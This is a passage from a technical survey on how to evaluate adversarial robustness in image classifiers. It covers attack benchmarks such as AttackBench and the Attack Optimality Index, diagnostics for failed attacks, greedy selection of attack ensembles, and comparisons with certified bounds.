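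Training against larger l-infinity attacks can make a classifier less robust to unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues increased the training budget from 4 to 16 grey levels on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The l-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score over the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as a stronger baseline than l-infinity training, but in their table the advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without it, the l2-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.2% and the l-infinity-trained one 10.4%.

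DINOv2's first place is also uncertain. Its accuracy under PGD falls only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the budget quadruples from 2/255 to 8/255, which suggests that PGD is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. Two of AutoAttack's attacks, APGD-CE and targeted APGD, reduce its accuracy to 0.0% even at 2/255. The core attacks also rely on PGD, so stronger optimisation might lower DINOv2's UA2 too.

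Norm training helped ResNet-50 here but made networks more fragile in Hsiung and colleagues' tests. The number of settings may explain the difference. Like an lp attack, Snow and Elastic can adjust many small details, while the five semantic changes have one setting each. Neither team tested this explanation directly, which could be done by gradually reducing the number of settings in one attack.

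### Learning where to put a distortion

An attack can also select which parts of the image to distort. The generator in *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user pick the distortions, such as Gaussian noise, blur or a brightness change. It needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients.

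The generator divides the image into square patches. For each patch, it measures how the probability of the true class changes when it adds the distortion there or removes an earlier one. An agent trained by reinforcement learning uses these measurements to pick which patches to distort and which to restore. Its reward is the shift in probability away from the true class, divided by the change in l2 distance, so it learns to get the most effect for the amount of distortion. If the user allows several types of distortion, the agent also chooses among them at each step. The process continues until the label changes or the steps run out.

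Restoring patches lets the agent correct earlier mistakes without planning several moves ahead. The computation needed for planning grows quickly with the number of moves. With 100 options per move, looking three moves ahead means considering a million sequences.

Sarkar and colleagues generated images against ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and VGG-16 and tested them on ten leading models for classifying corrupted images. They compared the results with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, standard image sets with fixed corruptions. On ImageNet at the highest severity, their noise had an average l2 size of 58.8, compared with 99.3 in ImageNet-C, and their blur 25.6, compared with 79.8. Accuracy still fell further on their images. This shows the value of choosing where to change the image, but ImageNet-C's corruptions weren't optimised against any model, so another optimised attack would be a harder comparison.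 Blur in scattered squares is also less natural than blur from a camera lens, which usually affects larger areas.

The images appear to transfer well between models. CIFAR-10 images made to fool one of the three networks left the other two with accuracies of 8.9% to 20.2%. These figures are surprisingly low, since random guessing would give 10%. The table's caption labels the figures as accuracy but also as mCE, an error measure, so they need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

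### Does the true label survive?

All these results assume that the altered image still belongs to its original class. A small lp budget usually ensures this, but a range of contrast or rotation settings may not. If the allowed changes can turn images from two classes into the same picture, no classifier can label both correctly. For example, a contrast factor of zero turns every image black. A classifier gives all black images the same label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on CIFAR-10 or 0.1% on ImageNet, however it was trained. Less extreme changes can cause the same problem, such as turning a handwritten 6 upside down, which makes it a 9.

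Low robust accuracy therefore means little without the range of allowed changes, which varies widely between papers. Hsiung and colleagues multiply contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, while *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses factors from 0.1, which turns a white pixel almost black, to 1.9.

A safe range also depends on the task. Changing an aeroplane's hue doesn't change its correct label, but a modest shift can give an orange the colour of a lemon, and ImageNet has classes for both fruits. Hsiung and colleagues allow any hue and report no human check of the labels, so some of the errors they count may be reasonable answers. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), which trains robot-control models to withstand changes in lighting, varies brightness, sharpness, contrast and saturation but keeps hue fixed, so that an instruction to pick up an object of a certain colour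 still matches the image.

Changes that are acceptable on their own can make an image unrecognisable when combined. *NAPPure* (2025) applies four types of change to traffic signs in one attack and reduces the strength of each to keep the signs recognisable.

The most direct way to check whether attacked images still show their labelled class is to ask people. Kaufmann and colleagues showed each image to four raters, who chose from a list of labels or marked the image as too corrupted. The majority answer was correct for 95.4% of the unaltered images and 91.2% of the attacked ones. DINOv2's accuracy fell by 58 percentage points under the same attacks, so images that no longer show their labelled class can explain only a small part of its errors. The Glitch attack preserves the class less reliably, with 16% of its images marked as corrupted or ambiguous.

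The raters knew that one of the listed labels was correct, which makes the task easier than naming the object unaided. The study also covers only medium strength, so it doesn't validate the benchmark's high setting. Human evaluations of colour attacks need further precautions. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of attacks without an lp limit, screens participants for colour blindness and English fluency.

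Generative models can now make more realistic changes with adjustable strength. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an image-generating diffusion model with small add-on networks that act as sliders. Increasing a slider's weight makes a change gradually more severe, so a tester can find the severity at which a classifier fails. An attacker could search over several slider weights together, as Joshi and colleagues did with facial attributes. But the generator might then change the object as well as its surroundings, so people would need to check the images that the search selects, not just a random sample.

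## Comparing attack implementations on equal terms

An evaluator with a large pool of attacks needs to know which ones are strong and which are just running badly. Published comparisons are a poor guide. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers test attacks on different models with different measures of success, rewrite attacks for software libraries without checking them against the original code, and allow some attacks far more computation than others.

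### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison of two attacks, or of two runs of one attack, changes only the thing under test.

| Held fixed | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Two networks of the same design can differ in robustness, so a weak model looks like a strong attack |
| Preprocessing | The attacks work on different functions, or with different budgets |
| Images | With 1,000 random images, a robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points |
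| Seeds | One attack gets a luckier starting point |
| Stopping rule | One attack stops at its first success while another goes on to shrink the change |
| Hyperparameters | A tuned attack competes with an untuned one |
| Queries | One attack gets more computation |

Preprocessing errors are easy to miss. Many networks first subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25 and the attack applies a budget of 8/255 after this step, the original pixel values can move by only 2/255. It is safest to treat preprocessing as part of the model, so the attack always starts from pixel values between 0 and 1.

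The effect of the seed depends on the attack and the model. It was negligible for A3 on the Gowal model, but Square Attack did much better with extra random starts on the k-winners-take-all model. *Less is more*, an analysis of AutoAttack's components, also reports that the benefit of random starts may vary with network architecture.

Iteration counts are a poor measure of computation because the work per iteration can vary widely between attacks. FMN makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while other attacks restart several times or search for their own settings. Counting every pass as a query puts all the attacks on a common scale.

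### How AttackBench works

*AttackBench* describes a benchmark with five stages:

1. Assemble a set of models. For CIFAR-10 there are five, namely an undefended network, a certified defence, two adversarially trained networks and a k-winners-take-all network. For ImageNet there are an undefended network and three adversarially trained ones.
2. Run every attack on every model, with at most 2,000 queries per image.
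3. Score each attack on each model against the best results from the whole pool.
4. Average each attack's scores over the models.
5. Rank the attacks separately for each norm.

The benchmark wraps the model and leaves the attack's code unchanged. The wrapper counts forward and backward passes for each image. After an image's 2,000 queries are used up, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change found at any point, even if the attack itself returns something worse.

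AttackBench runs fixed-budget attacks such as PGD at ten perturbation budgets (ε), because these attacks don't search for the smallest change themselves. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one failure and one success, then bisects between those two budgets. The ten runs share 2,000 queries, so each gets about 100 steps. The search makes fixed-budget attacks comparable with attacks that look for the smallest change, but a fixed-budget attack that needs a long run may do worse here than in a test at a single ε.

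### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

Let d_a(x) be the size of the smallest successful change that attack a finds for image x. It is zero if the model already mislabels the image and infinite if the attack fails. The attack frontier uses the smallest distance from any attack in the pool:

d*(x) = min over all attacks a of d_a(x).

Robust accuracy on the frontier at budget ε is the share of images for which d*(x) exceeds ε. It is never higher than robust accuracy under the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which must use the same attack for all images at each budget. In the earlier ten-image example, robust accuracy is 30% on the frontier and 60% under the Pareto Ensemble Attack.

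AttackBench summarises each attack by the area under its robustness curve,

AUREC_a = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀,

where ρ_a(ε) is robust accuracy under attack a and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches 0%. This area equals the average of d_a(x) over all the images, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The score is then

AOI = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − AUREC_a) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − AUREC*),

where ρ(0) is accuracy without an attack and AUREC* is the area under the frontier. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1, and one that fools no additional images within ε₀ scores 0. AttackBench calls this local optimality and its average over models global optimality. Scionis and colleagues call it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI).

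Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and two attacks find these distances:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 80% |
| Attack B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 60% |
| Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 100% |

Here ε₀ is 5, so attack A's distance of 6 counts as 5. A's AOI is (5 − 3.0) / (5 − 2.5) = 80%. If A had failed on image 4 altogether, its score would be the same.

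ε₀ depends on the single hardest image, which can make scores look closer than they are. If both attacks needed a distance of 45 for image 4, ε₀ would rise to 45 and the scores would become 98.5% and 96.9%, even with no change on the other three images. A score of 98% on one model and 80% on another therefore doesn't show that the attack came closer to the frontier on the first. The index also depends on the pool, as does the area that Sheatsley and colleagues used.

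### The best attacks

The AttackBench team tested 20 attacks, using six public libraries and, where available, the original authors' code. This gave 102 implementations, counting each norm separately. The paper and the AttackBench website both list 815 comparisons, but the paper's breakdown (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) adds up to 650. The table shows the highest average scores.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
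|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| l2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| l-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack designed for l0. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is large, with the runner-up, FMN, at 85.3%. Under l-infinity, ordinary APGD is only 0.1 points behind the targeted version. PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) wins under l1 but scores 39.3% under l0, so an attack's name says little about its strength until the norm is known.

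No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed smaller changes that another attack found. Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step size, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Few use Adam or momentum, although Adam was the best optimiser in the 576-attack experiment. The two findings are compatible because AttackBench compared finished attacks that differ in many ways besides their optimiser.

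The choice of models also affects the ranking. One implementation of FAB averages 75% on CIFAR-10 under l2, compared with 92.9% for DDN. The extended version of *AttackBench* reports that FAB scores 1.2% on the k-winners-take-all network and between 86% and 97% on the other four. Without that network, FAB would average 94.0% and DDN 95.3%.

### One name, several different attacks

Some of the largest differences were between versions of the same attack. On CIFAR-10 under l1, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26%. The team traced the gap to ART's default of starting APGD from five random points, where the original uses one. The extra starts used up ART's queries before it could try smaller budgets. This may not fully explain the gap, because the original code here is a special l1 version of APGD.

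The l2 results are a cleaner comparison. On the undefended network, ART's APGD scored 95.8% and the original implementation 97.9%. On a leading adversarially trained network, they scored 54.3% and 96.0%, so testing the library only on an undefended model would have revealed almost none of the problem.

On ImageNet under l-infinity, APGD scored 97.0% in the AdvLib library but 39.1% in the original code. The likely cause is the default loss, which is DLR in AdvLib and cross-entropy in the original. This isn't proven, because the team doesn't report a rerun with matching losses and the two versions did about equally well on CIFAR-10.

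Some implementations of FAB and Carlini–Wagner also waste queries by computing the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracting them. This takes two backward passes, while subtracting the logits first would take only one.

The team reports five programming errors and describes three that cause crashes:

- The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every starting image is already mislabelled.
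- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes if a label equals the number of classes.
- The l0 version of FMN in Foolbox can crash during its projection step.

An attack that fails silently is more dangerous than one that crashes, because it makes the model look robust. When TorchAttacks ran APGD on batches of images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never searched for an adversarial example. The same code was among the best l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, at about 98.5%, when it was given one image at a time.

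The benchmark's own score, the AOI, didn't reveal this failure. A single forward pass can only identify images that the model already mislabels, so the AOI should be 0, but the extended paper lists 66.2% for this run on the undefended CIFAR-10 network under l2. The run's 5.2% success rate and zero backward passes are much clearer warnings, and an evaluator should check both before trusting a score.

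### Six signs that an attack has failed

A low score shows that an attack did worse than others, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient-based attack can fail and an automatic check for each.

| Failure | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | BPDA |
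| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more between neighbouring points | Average over many points (EOT) |
| Discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Save the best image |
| Unfinished search | The loss is still improving at the end | More steps or a larger step size |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the substitute model but not the target | Include the whole defence in the attack |
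| Search gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

For noise, the check compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points very close to it:

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, capped at 1.

For an attack that minimises its loss, the check for an unfinished search records the lowest loss found so far at each step and measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the lowest loss fell from 5 to 1 over the whole run and was 1.2 ten steps before the end, the last ten steps contributed 0.2 / 4 = 5% of the improvement. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack needs a longer run.

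The order of the checks saves computation. The two gradient checks use only ten images and come first, because a full attack would be pointless if the gradients were useless. The next three checks use the results of the full attack. The last check, which removes the limit on how much the attack can change an image, again needs only ten images.

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks) returned the last image instead of the best one, so it could discard adversarial examples it had already found. On a k-winners-take-all network, this happened for 23% of the images. Saving those examples would have cut the reported robust accuracy from 67% to about 44% with no extra computation. AttackBench saves the best image itself, so a library's score there can be better than the results its users get.

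### What the repairs changed

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, then fixed the attacks. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on 100 images.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired attack | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 | No usable gradient |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 | Noisy gradient |
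| Input transformations (Guo) | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 | Noisy gradient |
| Ensemble diversity (Pang) | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only ten steps |
| One of Hu's detectors | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 | Gradients left too small |
| JPEG compression with reverse sigmoid | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 | Attack ignored the compression |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 | Search ended too early |

For four of the defences, the better of the two APGD attacks came within two points of the repaired attack, so running both would have been enough. The exceptions are k-winners-take-all, input transformations and JPEG compression, which disturb or block the gradient. Diagnosing why an attack fails matters most for defences like these, because other gradient-based attacks would have the same problem.

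The repair can require a lot of computation. For k-winners-take-all, Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random points. If the attack does this at every step, a run of 50 steps needs 100,000 gradients per image, far beyond AttackBench's limit of 2,000 queries. A strict limit is useful for comparing attacks, but an evaluator testing whether a defence works should also be willing to exceed it.

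The results show that the checks can explain known mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that the checks would catch new ones, because earlier work had already broken most of these defences and the team set the thresholds using the same models. The noise threshold at least has a wide margin, since V averaged 0.41 or more on the two noisy defences and at most 0.03 on the others. The checks flagged no problems with PGD on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

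False alarms may be a bigger problem with the last check. Pintor and colleagues applied APGD to six more robust models with no limit on the size of the change. It still failed on some of the ten images for every model, so they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The warning seems justified for a model by Stutz and colleagues. APGD failed on all ten images and left robust accuracy at 90%, while Scionis and colleagues report 0% under AutoAttack for what appears to be the same model. But when A3 searched for better attacks on what appear to be two of the other models, by Wu and by Sehwag, it changed their robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points. An attack can get stuck at very large distances and still work well within 8/255, so failing this check is a reason to try another loss but doesn't prove that the reported figure is wrong.

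### A record that others can rerun

A name such as "PGD" or "attack 227" isn't enough to reproduce a result, because default settings may differ between libraries and a later version of the code may have fixed a bug. The table shows what a full record could contain for attack 227 from the 576-attack pool, using invented settings.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Components | Cross-entropy, no saliency map, l-infinity steps, random restart, no change of variables, Adam |
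| Settings | Step size 0.01, Adam's decay rates, 500 iterations, range of the random start |
| Code | Exact version of the attack library and of the machine learning library |
| Model | Hash of the weights file, preprocessing, batch size |
| Images | Hash and true label of each image |
| Seeds | 42 for the first run, 43 to 47 for five restarts |
| Stopping rule | Continue after the first success and keep the smallest change |
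| Queries | Forward and backward passes for each image, counted separately |
| Results | Smallest distance so far, saved every ten queries, and the final altered image |

AttackBench identifies each test image by its SHA-512 hash, a short code computed from the image. This lets others check that they have the same images without the team redistributing copyrighted photographs. Even a tiny difference in the pixel values gives a different hash, so the check can also detect images that were resized differently. AttackBench saves each image's hash, distances and numbers of passes in a readable file, along with the running time.

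The seeds and the ten-query interval in the table come from Scionis and colleagues, who ran each attack for up to 1,000 queries on a fixed set of 1,000 images. At that rate, all 576 attacks would produce about 58 million distances for one model, which would take up about 230 megabytes. The altered images would take up about 7 gigabytes for CIFAR-10. They are worth keeping because anyone can rerun the model on them to confirm the wrong label and the distance. They should be stored at full precision, since rounding to 8-bit pixel values can undo a very small change.

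Saved distances also show how an attack would have done if it had stopped earlier. But in many attacks, the step sizes depend on the planned length of the run, so the first 200 queries of a 1,000-query run can be weaker than a run planned for 200.

Per-image results make the pool easy to extend. Someone with a new attack only has to run it on the same models and images, then keep the smaller of the old and new distances for each image. Accuracy figures alone don't allow this, because they don't show which images each attack succeeded on.

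## Choosing a small set of attacks that represents the pool

Running a whole pool on every new defence takes too much computation. At 1,000 queries each, the 576 attacks of Sheatsley and colleagues would need 576,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack needed at most 7,566 in tests by Scionis and colleagues. An evaluator can instead run the pool once on a few models, save the results for each image, and use them to choose a small ensemble for later tests.

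### Greedy selection

A3 uses a greedy method that starts with the strongest attack, then repeatedly adds the attack that fools the classifier on the most remaining images. In the invented example below, the classifier labels ten images correctly before any attack.

| Attack | Images fooled | Gain as first pick | Gain after P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 6 | 6 | |
| Q | 2 to 6 | 5 | 0 |
| R | 7, 8 | 2 | 2 |

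Running the two strongest attacks, P and Q, leaves four images correctly classified. The greedy method picks P and R, which leave only two, even though R is by far the weakest attack on its own.

There are about 10²¹ ways to choose ten attacks from 576, too many to check. The greedy method needs only 5,715 comparisons, all based on saved results, but it can miss the best combination. Suppose the pool also contains attack S, which fools images 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and attack T, which fools images 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. S and T together fool all ten images, but the greedy method still starts with P, and no second attack can then bring the total above eight.

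### AutoAE: choosing attacks and their running times

Liu and colleagues developed a greedy method called AutoAE that also decides how long each attack should run. Its candidates are pairs of an attack and a number of steps. At each stage, it adds the pair with the highest value of

(increase in the share of images fooled) / (number of steps added).

For example, if 200 steps of one attack would fool 60 more images and 50 steps of another would fool 20 more, AutoAE adds the second, because the second fools 0.4 more images per step and the first only 0.3. AutoAE stops when no pair would fool additional images or when the next pair would exceed the limit on total steps. It then deletes any run that duplicates a longer run of the same attack.

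An attack's gain can only shrink as the ensemble grows, because other attacks may already have fooled the same images. Liu and colleagues used this property, known as submodularity, to prove two guarantees. The ensemble fools at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best ensemble of the same candidates with the same total number of steps. Without a limit on steps, the expected number of steps is at most four times the minimum.

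The first guarantee is too loose to establish how robust a model is. If the best ensemble fools the model on 50 of 100 images, AutoAE could fool it on only 32 and still satisfy the guarantee. Measured robust accuracy would then be 68% instead of 50%. A better guarantee is unlikely, because improving on 63% in every case is NP-hard. Both guarantees apply only to the defence and images used to build the ensemble, so experiments are needed to find out how well it works on other defences.

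For those experiments, Liu and colleagues used five l-infinity attacks and six l2 attacks, each with eight possible running times. They built one ensemble for each norm, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two older adversarially trained models, which ranked only 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. The l-infinity ensemble had four attacks and the l2 ensemble had three. Building them took about half as much GPU time as CAA's search.

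The team then ran the two ensembles, unchanged, on 45 leading defences for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On 44 of them, the ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack and, where results existed, CAA. They set a new lowest robust accuracy for 29 defences.

Most of the improvements were tiny. On 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models tested under l-infinity, robust accuracy was less than 0.1 percentage points lower under the ensemble than under AutoAttack, a difference of fewer than ten images out of 10,000. The gains on ImageNet ranged from 0.18 to 1.44 points, and one l2 model's robust accuracy fell from 67.68% under AutoAttack to 64.40% under the ensemble. The results are good evidence that an ensemble chosen on weak defences can work on stronger ones, though mostly ones that also rely on adversarial training.

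Liu and colleagues built an ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model. They reported a robust accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under the general ensemble, but the 46.3% figure seems likely to be an error. The new ensemble came from the same candidates, and three of its four attacks closely resemble ones that AutoAttack or the general ensemble had already run on this model. The fourth, Carlini–Wagner, would therefore have to account for most of the 20-point drop, and the paper gives no breakdown by attack to check this. If the figure were correct, the general ensemble would have missed successful attacks on a fifth of the images, which would undermine the paper's main result.

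### Ensembles for the whole robustness curve

AutoAE chooses attacks for a single perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues instead looked for ensembles that come close to the attack frontier at every budget. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, which they call solvers. Four of them (FMN, DDN, PDPGD and σ-zero) appeared in earlier sections. The other three are PDGD (a relative of PDPGD), ALMA (an augmented Lagrangian method) and APGDmin, which the team adapted from APGD. APGD needs a fixed budget, but APGDmin reduces the budget after a success and increases it after a failure.

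Each solver has an untargeted run and a targeted run for each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Any wrong label counts as a success, even in a targeted run. Five of the solvers can also restart from five random points, which gives them 15 runs each. Every run lasts up to 1,000 queries, and the selection can include versions stopped at any multiple of 100 queries.

The greedy rule compares all permitted additions by

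(AOI after − AOI before) / (queries added),

where AOI is the Attack Optimality Index, a measure of how close a robustness curve comes to the frontier, averaged over the training models. For example, extending one run by 300 queries might raise the AOI by 0.6 points, while starting another run with 100 queries might raise it by 0.3. The rule chooses the new run, which gains more per query. It can include a restart only if the solver's basic run is already in the ensemble, and it can't give a less likely target class more queries than a more likely one.

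The team saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The table shows how many queries each solver received under l-infinity, including restarts and targeted runs.

| Solver | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| APGDmin with cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| APGDmin with DLR | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |

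The rule never takes queries away from a run, so each ensemble contains the smaller ensembles. An evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs if the result is unclear.

The selections also show that an attack's individual ranking is a poor guide to its value in an ensemble. DDN was among the best l2 attacks in AttackBench, but none of the three l2 ensembles includes it. Under l0, FMN scored more than twice as high as PDPGD in AttackBench's CIFAR-10 tests, but the largest l0 ensemble gives FMN 300 queries and PDPGD 3,200. The comparison is imperfect because the team changed part of PDPGD to make it better at finding sparse changes.

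### The results on 13 held-out models

Scionis and colleagues used 17 of 30 defences to choose the ensembles and the other 13 to test them. The average AOI on the 13 test defences was within 0.4 points of the average on the first 17 at every query limit and under every norm.

The split was a less demanding test because the held-out models were similar to the training models. Nine of the 13 held-out models have the same designers as at least one training model, and all 30 models went through some form of adversarial training. The small gap therefore shows that the ensembles work on other models of this kind, but a defence with a new mechanism might need different attacks.

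The next table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the held-out models. AutoAttack's average AOIs come from its published scores on each model. The last two columns use RobustBench's standard budget, except for l1, where they use AutoAttack's. A positive advantage means the ensemble reduced robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did.

| Norm | Models where the ensemble's AOI is at least as high | Average AOI, ensemble | Average AOI, AutoAttack | Models where its robust accuracy is at least as low | Average advantage |
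|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The frontier comes from the same pool as the ensembles, and AutoAttack isn't part of that pool. On any one model, the AOI compares both methods with the same frontier, so the one with the smaller area under its robustness curve always scores higher. A different frontier could therefore change which method wins only by changing the range of budgets over which the area is measured. The shared pool does affect how to read the scores. An AOI of 99.6% means that the ensemble comes close to the best result of these seven solvers, which may be some way from the true worst case.

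AutoAttack's curve is a bigger problem. AutoAttack doesn't return a smallest distance for each image, so the team ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. If robust accuracy is 40% at one budget and 30% at the next, the real curve could lie anywhere between those values. Robustness curves often flatten out when only a few difficult images remain, and a straight line across such a curve lies above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Elsewhere the error can go the other way, so its overall size is hard to judge, but it could easily exceed the l-infinity gap of about 0.3 points. A fairer test would reduce the ensemble's curve to the same ten budgets.

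Robust accuracy at a standard budget avoids both problems, though it favours AutoAttack, which concentrates its whole search on that budget. The ensemble still has a clear advantage under l2. Even the 4,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models, and on one ImageNet model the largest ensemble lowered robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under l-infinity the ensemble's advantage disappears, since four of its five successes are ties and AutoAttack is slightly stronger on average.

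AutoAttack can also stop attacking an image as soon as it succeeds, while a minimum-norm attack must keep searching for a smaller change. On the held-out models, AutoAttack's l-infinity runs used between 192 and 6,691 queries. An evaluator who needs only one l-infinity figure therefore has little reason to replace it. The ensembles are more useful for l2 tests and for complete robustness curves, which would require many separate runs of AutoAttack.

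### What coverage can mean

A small ensemble may represent a pool well by one standard and badly by another.

| Meaning of coverage | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variants | Count the attacks | Near-duplicates raise the count |
| Variety of mechanisms | Count the different ways of searching, such as gradients, random search and substitute models | Different mechanisms may fool the same images |
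| Distinct images fooled | Count the images that at least one attack fools | The result depends on the model, and all the attacks may miss the same images |
| Closeness to the worst case | Compare the smallest change found with the smallest that exists | The true minimum is rarely known |

The number of attack variants is the easiest measure to increase and the least informative. Greedy selection instead aims to fool as many distinct images as possible or, in the version by Scionis and colleagues, to find the smallest change needed to fool each image. Greedy selection works well as long as new defences resemble the training models.

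Greedy selection can discard an attack needed to test a different kind of defence. Suppose the gradient-free Square Attack adds no successes on a set of adversarially trained models. A greedy method would drop it, although it was the strongest member of AutoAttack on the k-winners-take-all model. It makes sense to keep at least one gradient-free attack, even if it adds nothing on the models used for selection. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks and can't faithfully test defences that obscure gradients.

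A high AOI can't reveal a weakness that the whole pool shares. Detecting one requires information from outside the pool.

### Checking against certified bounds

Attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certification gives a lower bound by using a verifier, a program that tries to prove for each image that no permitted change can alter the label. If the gap between the two bounds is small, the attacks must be close to the worst case. A large gap could come from weak attacks or a weak verifier.

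An exact solver removes this ambiguity by finding the smallest successful change. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) tried this on ten MNIST images. It used the verifier Reluplex to search for smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack had found, but some searches ran out of time.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran a much larger test under l-infinity, using about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine small networks per dataset. Their pool combined random noise with six attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge. On average, the smallest change the pool found was 4.1% larger than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10.

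These differences are small, but they can affect robust accuracy. If an image's true distance is 7.9/255, an attack that overshoots by 2.2% finds a distance of 8.07/255, and the image counts as robust at a budget of 8/255.

Marro and Lombardi also tested smaller pools by checking how well a linear function of the pool's distance predicted the true distance. Dropping FGSM and random noise made almost no difference. Three attacks (BIM, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner) did nearly as well as all seven in most settings. The choice of attacks therefore mattered more than their number, at least for predicting the true distance.

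This is the most direct evidence that a few good attacks can come close to the worst case, but it comes from networks with only about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. The normally trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of unaltered images correctly. The analysis also excludes the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases where the solver didn't find the exact minimum, and those cases may also be the hardest for attacks. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

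Larger networks usually require approximate verifiers. A common approach replaces each nonlinear step in the network's calculations with simpler constraints that also allow some outputs the real network can't produce. If one of those impossible outputs has the wrong label, the proof fails even if the image is safe. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared bounds of this kind with PGD's results on ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even the version that required the most computation left a substantial gap between the two.

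The usefulness of the bounds also depends on how the network was trained. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares two kinds of MNIST network at a perturbation budget of 0.1. A network trained for certification had 98.58% accuracy under attack and 98.52% certified accuracy, so the attacks could have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.06% of test images. An adversarially trained network had 98.95% accuracy under attack but almost 0% certified accuracy, so its bounds give almost no information about whether the attacks were strong.

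Verification problems are still much smaller than most tests on RobustBench. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe CIFAR-10 vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters and a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it is used in only 18 of the 3,618 problems, and some of these allow changes to just one pixel.

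Randomised smoothing gives another kind of certificate, which holds with high probability. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) explains that this certificate applies to a smoothed version of the classifier. It therefore can't show whether attacks on the original classifier were close to the worst case.

Verifiers can also have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks to mislabel chosen inputs while resisting ordinary attacks, then checked whether verifiers would wrongly declare them safe. With 206 of these hidden counterexamples, it found bugs in several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. That competition now includes a version of the test. It deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards ten for a correct one.

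### Planting adversarial examples

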